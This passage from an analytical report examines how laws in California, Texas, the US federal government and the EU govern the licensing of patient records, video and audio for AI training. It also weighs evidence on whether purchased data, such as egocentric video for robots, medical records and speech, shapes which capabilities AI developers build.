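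Protege's film and audio are harder to exempt. The California Privacy Protection Agency says that for a direct relationship, "the consumer must intend to interact with the business". An actor who signed a contract with a studio didn't intend to interact with Protege. Troveo has a direct relationship with the creators who sign up, but not with friends who appear in their videos. Calling the deal a licence is unlikely to help, because California's definition of selling includes disclosing data in return for money or anything else of value.

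In California, receiving or accessing data counts as collecting it. This weakens what might be Protege's best argument, that it never collects the footage if the files stay with a studio until a developer orders them. A broker would struggle to filter, combine and convert files without accessing them.

The law covers only businesses of a certain size or type, including those that buy or sell the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. An archive of 500,000 hours of video could show that many Californians, so Protege would probably have to register because of its unpublished footage and conversations, unless it made the people in them unidentifiable.

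Registration would do little for those people, though. A woman who walks through the background of a shot can give DROP her email address, but the broker has no email address in the video file to match it against. The act works well for the older kind of broker, which sells lists of names and addresses, but much less well for one that sells recordings.

### Rules for contracts over patient data

California regulates the licensing of de-identified patient records by requiring certain contract terms. *Section 1798.148* of the California Civil Code (2023) covers any sale or licence in which one party lives or does business in the state. The contract must disclose that the data includes de-identified patient information, prohibit the buyer from re-identifying anyone, and let the buyer pass the data only to companies bound by terms at least as strict. Many AI developers are based in California,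 so these terms have probably applied to much of the US trade since 2021.

The same section bans re-identification, with exceptions for purposes such as treatment, public health and regulated research. The ban is more useful than the contract clause because it also applies to people who never signed a contract. The holder can still hire someone to test whether people in the data can be re-identified, provided the contract allows no other use of the results and the tester returns or destroys whatever they re-identify.

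The section doesn't specify whether releasing a model that can reproduce a patient's note counts as disclosing the note, so the licence has to. The section also gives patients no right to refuse the sale or to learn about it.

Texas is more permissive about de-identified data. *Section 509.002* of its Business and Commerce Code excludes such data from the state's broker law if the broker takes reasonable technical precautions, publicly promises not to re-identify anyone and imposes obligations on recipients by contract.

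### Selling data abroad

A Justice Department rule restricts the sale of Americans' records, even de-identified ones, to buyers linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It applies to companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and foreign individuals who live mainly there. The main provisions took effect on 8 April 2025, and some audit and reporting duties followed that October, according to the Justice Department's *Data Security*.

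The rule applies once the data covers more than a set number of Americans within 12 months.

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, including facial images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
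| Certain personal identifiers, such as social security numbers | 100,000 people |

A multimodal data set is more likely to be covered by the rule than its parts are, because combined data is subject to the lowest threshold that applies to anything in it. Suppose a broker has notes on 5,000 patients and genomes for 50 of them. Each collection is too small to be covered on its own, but together they are subject to the genomic threshold of 100 people, which the notes alone exceed.

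A US broker may not sell covered data to these buyers. It may hire a supplier in one of the six countries, for instance to label scans, if it meets federal security requirements. But it may not give that supplier access to bulk genomic data. When it sells to a developer in any other foreign country, such as France, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries. The rule makes exceptions for some clinical research and drug approvals, and it excludes widely distributed media. It protects only Americans' data, so it doesn't prevent anyone from selling footage of Indian tailors to a Chinese robot company.

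The Justice Department applies the rule to data even if it is anonymised, de-identified or encrypted, while HIPAA treats the same de-identified records as safe enough to sell freely within the United States. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a foreign intelligence service is better at re-identifying patients than an ordinary buyer and has more data to match the records against. But such a service could also obtain a stolen copy of records sold domestically, and neither rule requires anyone to ask patients whether they accept that risk.

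### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

The Commission's template asks for more detail about scraping than about licensing. A large developer must list the web domains it scraped most heavily. For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to say that it has licences and what kinds of content they cover, such as text or video. It doesn't have to name the sellers or give prices. For other private data, including data from intermediaries, it must name the data sets that are already publicly known and describe the rest in general terms. A hospital's small model for reading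 chest scans probably doesn't need a summary, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI that is available to Californians and was released or substantially changed since 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of its data sets, whether it bought or licensed any of them, and whether they contain personal information.

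The question about personal information has a gap similar to the Delete Act's. California does not count properly de-identified data as personal information, so a developer that trained on ten million de-identified patient records could truthfully answer that they contained no personal information. Patients would learn more if developers also had to answer a separate question about health data.

Some developers already describe their sources in general terms elsewhere. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which was not written as a disclosure under either law, lists the public internet, data from users and crowd workers, and "datasets that we license from third party businesses". It does not specify whether those datasets include films, phone calls or medical records. Adding the type of data would improve the description, cost almost nothing and reveal few trade secrets. A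 patient who wanted to know whether her own hospital's archive was included would also need the name of the data holder, which developers and brokers have commercial reasons to keep secret. The hospital itself could publish a list of its licences without revealing how any developer had combined the data.

### Europe's permits for health data

The European Health Data Space, which became law in March 2025, will give developers a way to use health records without buying them. Hospitals and other holders, apart from the smallest, will have to make their data available when a public body approves a request. The main rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, and the rules for some kinds of data, including genetic data, apply from March 2031.

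A developer will apply to a "health data access body" in an EU country and explain what data it needs and why. The body normally has three months to decide. Permitted purposes include scientific research, which covers training and testing AI for health care. The law forbids using the data for marketing or for decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums.

The developer will work with the data, usually de-identified records, inside a secure environment and won't receive a copy. It may take out only results that contain no personal data. As with existing secure environments, the main difficulties are getting enough computing power and checking a trained model before it leaves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a developer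 may have to show that its model doesn't reproduce patients' records before it can take the model out.

People can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Countries may override the opt-out for certain important public purposes, but only public bodies and those working for them can use this exception, so it doesn't cover ordinary commercial projects. Opting out doesn't withdraw data from projects that already have a permit, so it will be most useful to people who hear about it before 2029.

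Fees are supposed to reflect the cost of processing the application and preparing the data. A hospital can recover its expenses but can't charge more because the developer is rich or the hospital's archive is rare, and patients receive nothing. Limiting fees to costs addresses the complaint that hospitals profit from records without patients' agreement. It also gives hospitals less reason to improve their records than a sale would, although a legal duty to supply the data partly makes up for that.

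Hospitals may still make private deals to share data outside the system, provided they comply with the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. A developer may prefer such a deal if it wants its own copy of the data or doesn't want to wait for a permit.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that could make such deals easier. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable way to identify the people in it, even if another company could. Suppose a French hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and licenses the records to a developer. If the developer couldn't realistically identify the patients, it might be able to treat the records as outside the GDPR. That would bring European law closer to HIPAA, while AI agents are making re-identification easier.

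The Commission also proposed to state explicitly that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, unless another law requires consent. Developers would have to balance those interests against people's rights and give people an unconditional right to object. People can use that right only if they know a developer has their data, which again depends on disclosure. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the changes before they become law.

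### Data trusts and unions

Some proposals would let people bargain over their data as a group. In a data trust, trustees manage members' data and have a duty to act in their interest. In a data union, representatives negotiate with buyers, much as a trade union negotiates over wages. Jia and colleagues also mention cooperatives, whose members pool their data, and give MIDATA in health care as an example.

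The trustees or representatives decide which uses to allow, within rules the members have accepted. Those rules also govern payment, so a union might divide the money among its members, while a patients' trust might spend it on research into their disease. Either could refuse a buyer that most members distrusted, which no individual patient can do effectively.

The main obstacle for patients is that the hospital also has a copy. A US patient can obtain her record and give it to a trust, but the hospital can still de-identify its own copy and license it to a company the trust has refused. The trust would need to offer something the hospital couldn't. It might combine a member's records from several hospitals without the errors of token-based matching, prove that she agreed to AI training, and ask her for new information later. Developers who care about provenance might pay more for that, but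 the trust would first have to recruit thousands of patients.

Workers are in a stronger position because a developer needs them to keep recording. If tailors all refused to wear cameras, a company would have no footage to sell. Collective bargaining, which has already worked for Le Monde's journalists, therefore looks more promising for new recordings than for old archives. Negotiators for a group could still accept a deal that suited most members but exposed a minority, such as patients with a rare disease. A trust could let those patients withdraw from particular licences.

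### Selling one's own data

Direct sale, as on Neon for phone calls or Sinima for film, lets the people who supply the data decide whether to sell it and gives them most of the money. It suits people such as Peter Hollens, who have a lot of distinctive material.

It suits patients less well. If a developer paid $1 million for 100,000 records, each patient would receive at most $10, and less after the cost of checking the records and making the payments. A patient with a rare disease could ask for more, but her record would also be the easiest to re-identify. Small payments are most tempting to people who need the money, so a market built this way could collect far more data from poor people than from rich ones. That would be unfair, and the data would be a poor sample for training.

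Paying the seller also does nothing for the other people in a phone call or home video, or for relatives who share the seller's genes. A platform could require consent from everyone in a recording, but that would rule out much of the spontaneous material developers want.

Direct sale also creates a risk of fraud. A hospital has little reason to fabricate patient records, but an individual paid per recording could upload somebody else's calls or a conversation between two chatbots. The buyer would need to verify the seller's identity, so someone would have to keep the information that de-identification removes. An intermediary would probably do this work and charge a fee.

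### An exchange that measures value

Jia and colleagues propose an exchange that would match data to the models it could improve and track whose data was used. Developers would describe the task, and the exchange would train small models on samples from different sources to estimate how much the full data would improve the large model. Sources whose data worked well together would form a temporary union for that task, and developers could bid for their combined data.

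This could help small data holders. A clinic with 300 unusual scans is unlikely to attract a large developer by itself, but the exchange might find that its scans fill a gap in a bigger collection. The contributors could divide the payment by Shapley values and perhaps receive a percentage of the developer's later revenue. Developers might accept this in return for clearer rights to the data. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 data sets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the listed licences contained errors.

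The proposal does not settle who would run the exchange, and the operator would have great influence over prices. Small tests may predict the value of text for language models better than the value of scans or movement data for other systems, and contributors could tailor their data to score well in the tests without making it more useful. Testing millions of data sets could also become too expensive. Jia and colleagues describe these as open research problems and have not built a pilot.

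Paying patients is also difficult because someone has to know whose record is whose after the hospital has de-identified it. A separate organisation like N3C's honest broker could keep the key linking records to patients and make the payments, but the key would attract thieves and cost money to protect. If each patient's share is only a few dollars, it might make more sense to pay a patients' organisation or fund the hospital's care.

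### A public repository

In July 2026 the US health department published *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026). The report studies a different approach, in which researchers and developers would obtain de-identified health data from a public repository. It is not official policy, and the repository doesn't exist yet.

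A committee that included patients, clinicians and AI researchers would set the rules and publish its decisions. Anyone could use low-risk data. More sensitive data, such as records of rare diseases, would require an agreement that stated the purpose, limited redistribution and set an end date. Users would need training in research ethics and privacy. Hospitals would keep ownership of what they contributed, but the rules on ownership and access do not include payment for hospitals or patients.

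The framework is stricter than HIPAA in one useful respect, because a hospital would have to explain how it obtained patients' consent and authorisation and how it told them that their records would be used to train AI. Many existing archives would probably fail this test because the hospitals never told their patients. The repository could accept these archives with a plain statement that patients were not asked, which would be honest but would weaken its claim to be more ethical than a broker. It would be better to start with newer records from patients who had received notice and a chance to opt out.

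It is harder to see why a hospital would contribute, since offering its records to everyone for free would reduce what it could earn from them through Protege. Public funders could require contributions from the projects they pay for, but this would produce research data, not necessarily the routine records that developers want most. Open data also cannot be recalled. A file that looks low-risk today may be easy to re-identify in five years, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded it. Developers also could not rely on the public records as evaluation data.

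### Whether strict rules favour large companies

A common objection to stricter rules is that only large companies can afford them. A developer that pays $100,000 for lawyers and audits spends a fifth of a $500,000 data budget, but only 0.2% of a $50 million one. Large data holders have the same advantage, because a national hospital network can spread the cost of expert de-identification over millions of records, while a rural clinic may give up on selling its data. The market is already concentrated, with OpenAI, Google and Perplexity as the buyers in 33 of the 73 public deals that Jia and colleagues collected.

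The objection is strongest for consent. A company with a popular app can ask a hundred million users for consent and make "I accept" the easiest button to press, while a start-up with no users has to buy data. The Delete Act favours large companies in a similar way, because a company that sells data it collected directly from its customers generally doesn't count as a broker. A start-up's supplier may have to register and process deletion requests, but a large developer that trains on its own users' posts doesn't have to. CalPrivacy's board also voted in 2026 to raise brokers' annual fee from $6,000 to $9,500, according to Rutan & Tucker, though the fee is small compared with the cost of an audit.

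But weak rules also favour large companies. Google can train its video model on YouTube whether or not a licence market exists, and a rich developer can afford to scrape first and settle later. A start-up that did the same might not survive one lawsuit. Clear rules about what a licence must contain could save small companies money by leaving them less to negotiate. California's required terms for patient data, for example, take up a few lines of a contract.

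How a rule affects small and large companies depends on its design. The European system offers small developers the same records as large ones and lets public bodies reduce fees for very small companies. A public repository would reduce the cost of basic data for everyone. Requiring companies to publish the kinds of data they license would cost little, whatever their size. Requiring individual consent for every old record would cost far more, and the companies that already have the most data would be best able to pay for it.

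## Do data markets influence which capabilities are trained?

Buying data improves some abilities, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments on robots. It is much less certain that developers work on those abilities because the data is for sale. For some purposes, they can also use scraped video, free research collections or better general models.

### Which came first, the goal or the data?

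Developers may build some abilities sooner or better because they can buy suitable data, and neglect others because they can't. Or a developer may first pick a goal, such as a robot that folds laundry, and then pay someone to film people folding laundry. The robot and the invoice would look the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the goal or the available data came first.

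Data markets influence which capabilities are trained only if the data improves a capability more than whatever the developer would otherwise have used, and the supply of that data changed what the developer did. A training experiment can establish the improvement, but not whether the developer would have chosen a different goal if the data had been unavailable or more expensive.

Timing suggests that buyers often set their goals before they look for data. Demand for workplace archives emerged suddenly in 2025, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, and SimpleClosure began selling its clients' data only the following April. Surge AI buys such archives to build environments in which AI agents practice tasks, so the plan to train agents probably came before the search for old Slack messages. AstraZeneca was developing cancer drugs long before it licensed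 Tempus's records.

However, prices can still influence how a developer pursues its goal. In China, an hour of camera video sells for $15 to $44, while an hour of remote-control data sells for $74 to $148. A company that wants a better robot therefore has a reason to buy video, and its robot will then improve most at the skills it can learn from video. This weaker version of the claim is easier to test.

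### Nvidia's GR00T 2

Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, a model that controls robots, on 9 November 2026. It predicts the robot's next movements and what the camera will see as a result, which lets it learn from ordinary video that contains no motor commands. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robots operated by remote control.

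Nvidia also tested how much the video contributed. 易 reported that average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of egocentric video increased from none to the full set. These figures are not success rates, because a robot can make progress on a task without finishing it. If the version with video also trained for longer, some of the gain came from the extra computing rather than the footage.

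The test also doesn't show that video was the best use of the money. At the Chinese prices, 403,000 hours of video would cost roughly $6 million to $18 million, though Nvidia may have paid much less. The same money would buy about 80,000 to 120,000 hours of remote control, three to five times what Nvidia used. A buyer would want to know whether the video or the extra remote control would improve the robot more.

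Small amounts of robot data made a large difference in another Nvidia test. On 50 tasks the robot had not performed before, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on average without a demonstration, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia's own announcement, gives the same figures for one and five demonstrations. Five demonstrations take less than three minutes of robot time. For a factory that needs one task done, three minutes of commissioned data may therefore be the most valuable purchase, although the earlier training on video may partly explain why so little is enough.

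### How far more video helps

Other studies have measured the effect of adding more human video. Nvidia's earlier EgoScale project trained models for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. Nvidia calls the result "the first-ever scaling law for robot dexterity", and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives the figures. *ZEGO* (2026) reports that Dyna Robotics, which used more than a million hours of video, measured progress on 14 tasks. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used much less footage but controlled the comparison more tightly.

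| Model | Hours of human video | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 | Task completion rose from 30% to 71% |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000 to 1 million | Average score rose from 20% to 53% |
| GR00T 2 | 0 to 403,000 | Average progress rose from 50% to 70% |
| EgoStudy, movement only | 18 to 1,850 | Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% |
| EgoStudy, movement and future video | 18 to 1,850 | Success rose from 39.6% to 45.4% |

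The robots, tasks and scoring differ, so a high score in one row doesn't mean a better model than a low score in another.

Each further gain costs much more than the last. Dyna-2 gained 33 points over three tenfold increases in video, an average of 11 points per increase. If each increase added 11 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours at Chinese prices would cost about $135,000 to $400,000, while going from 100,000 to a million hours would cost $13.5 million to $40 million for the same improvement. A fall in the price of footage therefore matters most to developers working at the largest scale.

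The success rates in EgoStudy are inconclusive. Yuan and colleagues tested each version in 240 attempts in a simulated kitchen, so a gain of 5.5 points is 13 extra successes. The standard error of such a difference is about 4.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. Both models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Yuan and colleagues' measurements of movement are more informative. They kept the robot data and the number of training steps the same and changed only the human video. The models became better at predicting where a robot's wrist would go, with errors 19% to 20% lower on recordings from a real robot, but they did not consistently improve at predicting how the wrist turned or where the fingertips were. The researchers suggest that fine movements transfer poorly because human and robot hands differ too much and software estimates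 finger positions too inaccurately.

EgoScale did improve a robot's dexterity, but under more favourable conditions. The robot's hand was similar to a human hand, and Nvidia supplemented the video with about 50 hours of human recordings made with gloves and wrist cameras, plus about four hours of robot data. Video can evidently help with finger movements if the developer also pays for a little specialised data.

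Video has a similar weakness with objects. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) used footage that the company Mecka had collected from 14,019 people. The models predicted the next frames from one picture and a description of the person's movements. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the predicted outline of a hand or object overlapped the real one. With more footage, the score levelled off at about 0.8 for hands and about 0.57 for objects. In one example, the model placed the hands almost perfectly but showed the paper they were folding in the wrong shape.

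Dong and colleagues also found that drawings of the person's skeleton could cheaply replace much of the footage. With a drawing for each frame, 300 hours of video produced hands as accurate as about 15,000 hours did without drawings. At Chinese prices, the 14,700 hours saved would cost roughly $220,000 to $650,000. The drawings did not remove the ceiling on accuracy for objects, probably because the footage still lacked any record of force or friction.

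These results support the weaker version of the claim. If developers buy head-camera footage because it is cheap, their robots will probably learn to reach for things before they learn to fold paper or handle cloth. The experiments don't show that anyone abandoned plans to build a better folding robot for lack of data.

### Free alternatives to bought footage

Much of the evidence that human video is useful for training robots comes from footage nobody bought for the experiment. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned about 1,900 hours of footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot data. The team recorded only seven of the original hours and took the rest from existing research collections. Software treated the gap between a person's thumb and fingers as the opening of a robot's gripper. It repeated the conversion for 15 types of robot, so the 18,000 hours count many of the same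 actions several times.

Wang and colleagues then compared training on robot data alone with training on an equal mix of robot and converted data. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so neither had more compute. The mixed model succeeded in 68.1% of attempts under ordinary simulated conditions, compared with 62.2% for the robot-only model. When the researchers randomly varied conditions such as lighting and clutter, the gap narrowed, with success rates of 53.5% and 50.9%. A mix with only a quarter converted data brought almost no benefit in either test.

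Web video can also replace recordings of robots. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video selected from a web collection and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. The model first trained on human video had a success rate 52.5% higher on familiar tasks and 90% higher in unfamiliar conditions. Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of places, objects and actions in human video.

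EgoStudy, by Yuan and colleagues, also found that variety mattered more than volume. Models trained on a single collection made errors in wrist position 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those trained on a mixture of similar size. A broker can add variety by recruiting people in many countries, but the web already has plenty of it.

By November 2026 Nvidia had also released 100,000 hours of egocentric video for anyone to use. This is about a quarter of the amount it used for GR00T 2, and a small company could train on it without paying a broker. The release supports the view that human video affects what robots learn, but it weakens the argument that the market decides who gets that video. A developer that scrapes video instead of using a free collection still faces legal risk.

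Processing data may be a bigger obstacle than buying it. Yuan and colleagues kept only about 1,850 of roughly 18,000 raw hours after filtering. Dyna's engineers had to raise their processing system's capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week, according to Lorica. A developer without such a system would gain little from a million hours of footage, even at a low price.

### Do patients' records make better medical models?

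Tempus's model for AstraZeneca and Pathos is a useful case because the web has nothing comparable to Tempus's cancer records. To find out what the records contributed to the model's capabilities, someone would have to train a similar model without them and test both on the same tasks. A buyer's acceptance test can't show this, because it only checks whether the model does what the contract requires.

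Academic researchers have made such comparisons, mostly with records they didn't have to buy. Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, tested 12 models on three tasks that required reading hospital notes. Small models trained on such notes matched or beat much larger models trained on general text.

A later study, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), reached a similar result with NYU Langone's own records. It tested models on predictions that hospitals need, such as which patients would return within 30 days. After all the models were fine-tuned on examples of these tasks, one initially trained partly on hospital notes ranked patients by risk about 4% to 7% better than general models up to 70 times its size.

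Specialised training looks much less useful on medical questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. The medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%, with no clear difference in the rest. Many of the medical models were trained on papers and textbooks, which are also in general models' training data, rather than on patients' records.

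These results are compatible because a general model can learn from the web what a drug does, but not how doctors at a particular hospital write their notes or which of their patients tend to return. Licensed records should therefore help most with predictions about real patients and least with exam questions. All the models in these studies are weaker than those of late 2026, so the advantage of training on records may have shrunk.

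Claude Opus 5, a general model, set a record score on Vals AI's test of medical billing codes in October 2026. But Anthropic trains partly on licensed data, which may include medical records, so the score isn't clear evidence that models improve without such records. The same problem affects any comparison that assumes a commercial model was trained without licensed data.

### Speech, and people the data leaves out

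Speech recognition shows how closely performance can follow the amount of data. OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that the error rate halved for roughly every 16-fold increase in training data for a language. In symbols:

error in language A / error in language B = (hours in B / hours in A)^(1/4)

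If language A had 10 hours of training data and language B had 10,000, the model would make about 5.6 times as many errors in A as in B. This is an average, and some languages did better or worse than the formula predicts.

Whisper's gaps reflect what was on the web, because OpenAI did not rely on a licensing market for this audio. A market could reduce these gaps by paying people to record neglected languages, or preserve them if buyers wanted mostly English. At Neon's rate of $18 per hour of speech, paying speakers for 1,000 hours would cost $18,000, which need not be the obstacle. Recruiting speakers, transcribing the recordings and checking the transcripts could easily cost more, and a developer expects little revenue from a language with few paying customers.

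Meta has shown that a company can fill such gaps without expecting to sell much. For its *Omnilingual ASR* project (2025), it decided which languages to cover rather than leaving that to the market, and worked with local organisations that paid people to record languages with little existing data. It released a model covering more than 1,600 languages and reported that the model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them.

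Speech recognition works badly for some groups even in languages with many buyers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the sound rather than from differences in vocabulary. Recordings of Black Americans could be obtained in 2020, so the more likely explanation is that the companies collected too few or didn't test their systems on enough Black speakers.

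Medical data has similar gaps. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined 56 studies that trained medical AI on US patients from identifiable places. Forty of them included patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states contributed no patients to any of them. Commercial brokers could improve on this, since Truveta and Syndesis reach many more hospitals than a typical university study. But small rural clinics may still be missing, and people who rarely see a doctor leave few records to sell.

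Leaving a group of patients out of the training data can make a model less accurate for that group. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three programs that detect skin cancer and found that they performed worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on the researchers' own collection of only 656 images closed the gap between light and dark skin. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and the ability changed as a result. It also shows that filling a gap can take very little data, so cost was probably not what had stopped developers.

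Patients with rare diseases are easy to re-identify, so a careful data holder will protect their privacy by removing details from their records or leaving the records out. The market can therefore undersupply this data even when buyers are willing to pay for it.

### General models, synthetic data and users' own data

Progress in general models is the strongest evidence that models can gain an ability without specialised data. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a model designed mainly for programming and reasoning, on the day Nvidia presented GR00T 2. 易 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic said this was better than most models built specifically to control robots had scored. In October, Nvidia had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using agent software, succeeded in 74.8% of attempts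 on another simulated test and beat several specialised models.

Specialised models still have the advantage of speed. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose an action, which is too slow for a robot that has to catch a slipping part, while a light version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds. The two kinds of model also work well together. In tests where a robot assembled three types of toy, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts on its own, and in 97 or 98 when a reasoning model planned the work and corrected mistakes.

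Synthetic data is another partial substitute. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), Nvidia described the training data for GR00T N1, an earlier model, as a pyramid with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real robot data at the top. Software can also turn a few human demonstrations into robot data. *EgoMirror* (2026) converted 50 human demonstrations for each of five tasks. Models trained on the converted data succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 52% for models trained on 50 robot demonstrations per task. The difference is small, but collecting human demonstrations doesn't require a robot.

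Protege, which sells real patient records and so has an interest in the claim, argues that synthetic patients don't reproduce the randomness of real cases. The argument is plausible, especially for evaluation, because a model that generates patients can only draw on what it has learned. It is weaker for images of common conditions, where a developer may mainly need more examples of a familiar pattern.

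Large companies can also use data from their own customers. Google has YouTube, and Epic trained its prediction models on records held in its software. For these companies, access to users probably influences what they build more than anything a broker offers. The market matters more to a start-up without users, which has to license data, find free data or work on something else.

### An experiment that would settle it

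The tests of human video are an exception. MIT Technology Review found that no company has published such a comparison for workplace data. Newsroom America reports a reasonable opinion, though not a measurement, from Nick Heiner, an experienced buyer who leads the work on practice environments at Surge AI. He believes that varied and detailed Slack messages from a single firm can be more valuable than another firm's messages, emails and calendars combined.

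A useful experiment would train three copies of the same model with the same computing power. The first would be trained on licensed data. The second would be trained on the best alternative available for the same budget, such as filtered web data, synthetic examples or new examples written by paid experts. The third would continue training on the original data, to show how much of any gain came from the extra training.

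The comparison needs equal budgets because the types of data differ in price. At the top of the Chinese price ranges, $1 million buys about 22,700 hours of camera video or 6,800 hours of robot data collected by remote control. Ma and colleagues instead compared 5,000 hours of human video with 5,000 hours of robot data, which measures how much a model learns per hour of data rather than per dollar. The budget for licensed data must also cover its full cost, including the legal checks and the engineers who prepare it.

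An independent tester should write the tasks before training begins and keep them secret. Tasks for a medical model would involve patients and hospitals absent from the training data. Robots would work in unfamiliar homes, and office agents would handle records from a company whose archive had never been sold. Some tasks should be close to what the licensed data covers and others far from it, because a model that gets better at billing codes may not get better at diagnosis.

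The test also has to be large enough to detect a difference between models. If one model succeeds 40% of the time and another 45%, each needs about 1,500 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. EgoStudy used 240. The teams should also repeat the training several times, since two runs on identical data can produce different results.

This experiment would show whether licensed data improves a model more than the alternatives do, but not whether the market changes developers' goals. To test that, a broker could offer random discounts on different types of data and record which abilities its customers worked on afterwards. Customers might not want to disclose their plans, and the discounts would have to be large enough to matter to a company that spends millions on computing.

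Nvidia's release of 100,000 hours of video offers a cheaper test, because it reduced the price of that footage to zero for everyone at once. Researchers could list the tasks that are common in the footage and a matching set of tasks that are equally useful but absent from it. They could then measure how much smaller developers' robots improve over the next two years:

effect of the free data = gain on tasks in the footage − gain on tasks missing from it

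If the supply of data influences what developers build, robots should improve faster at tasks that appear in the training footage than at tasks that don't. A fair test would need both sets of tasks to be equally hard and equally profitable, which is difficult to arrange, since people film common chores partly because they would pay a robot to do them.
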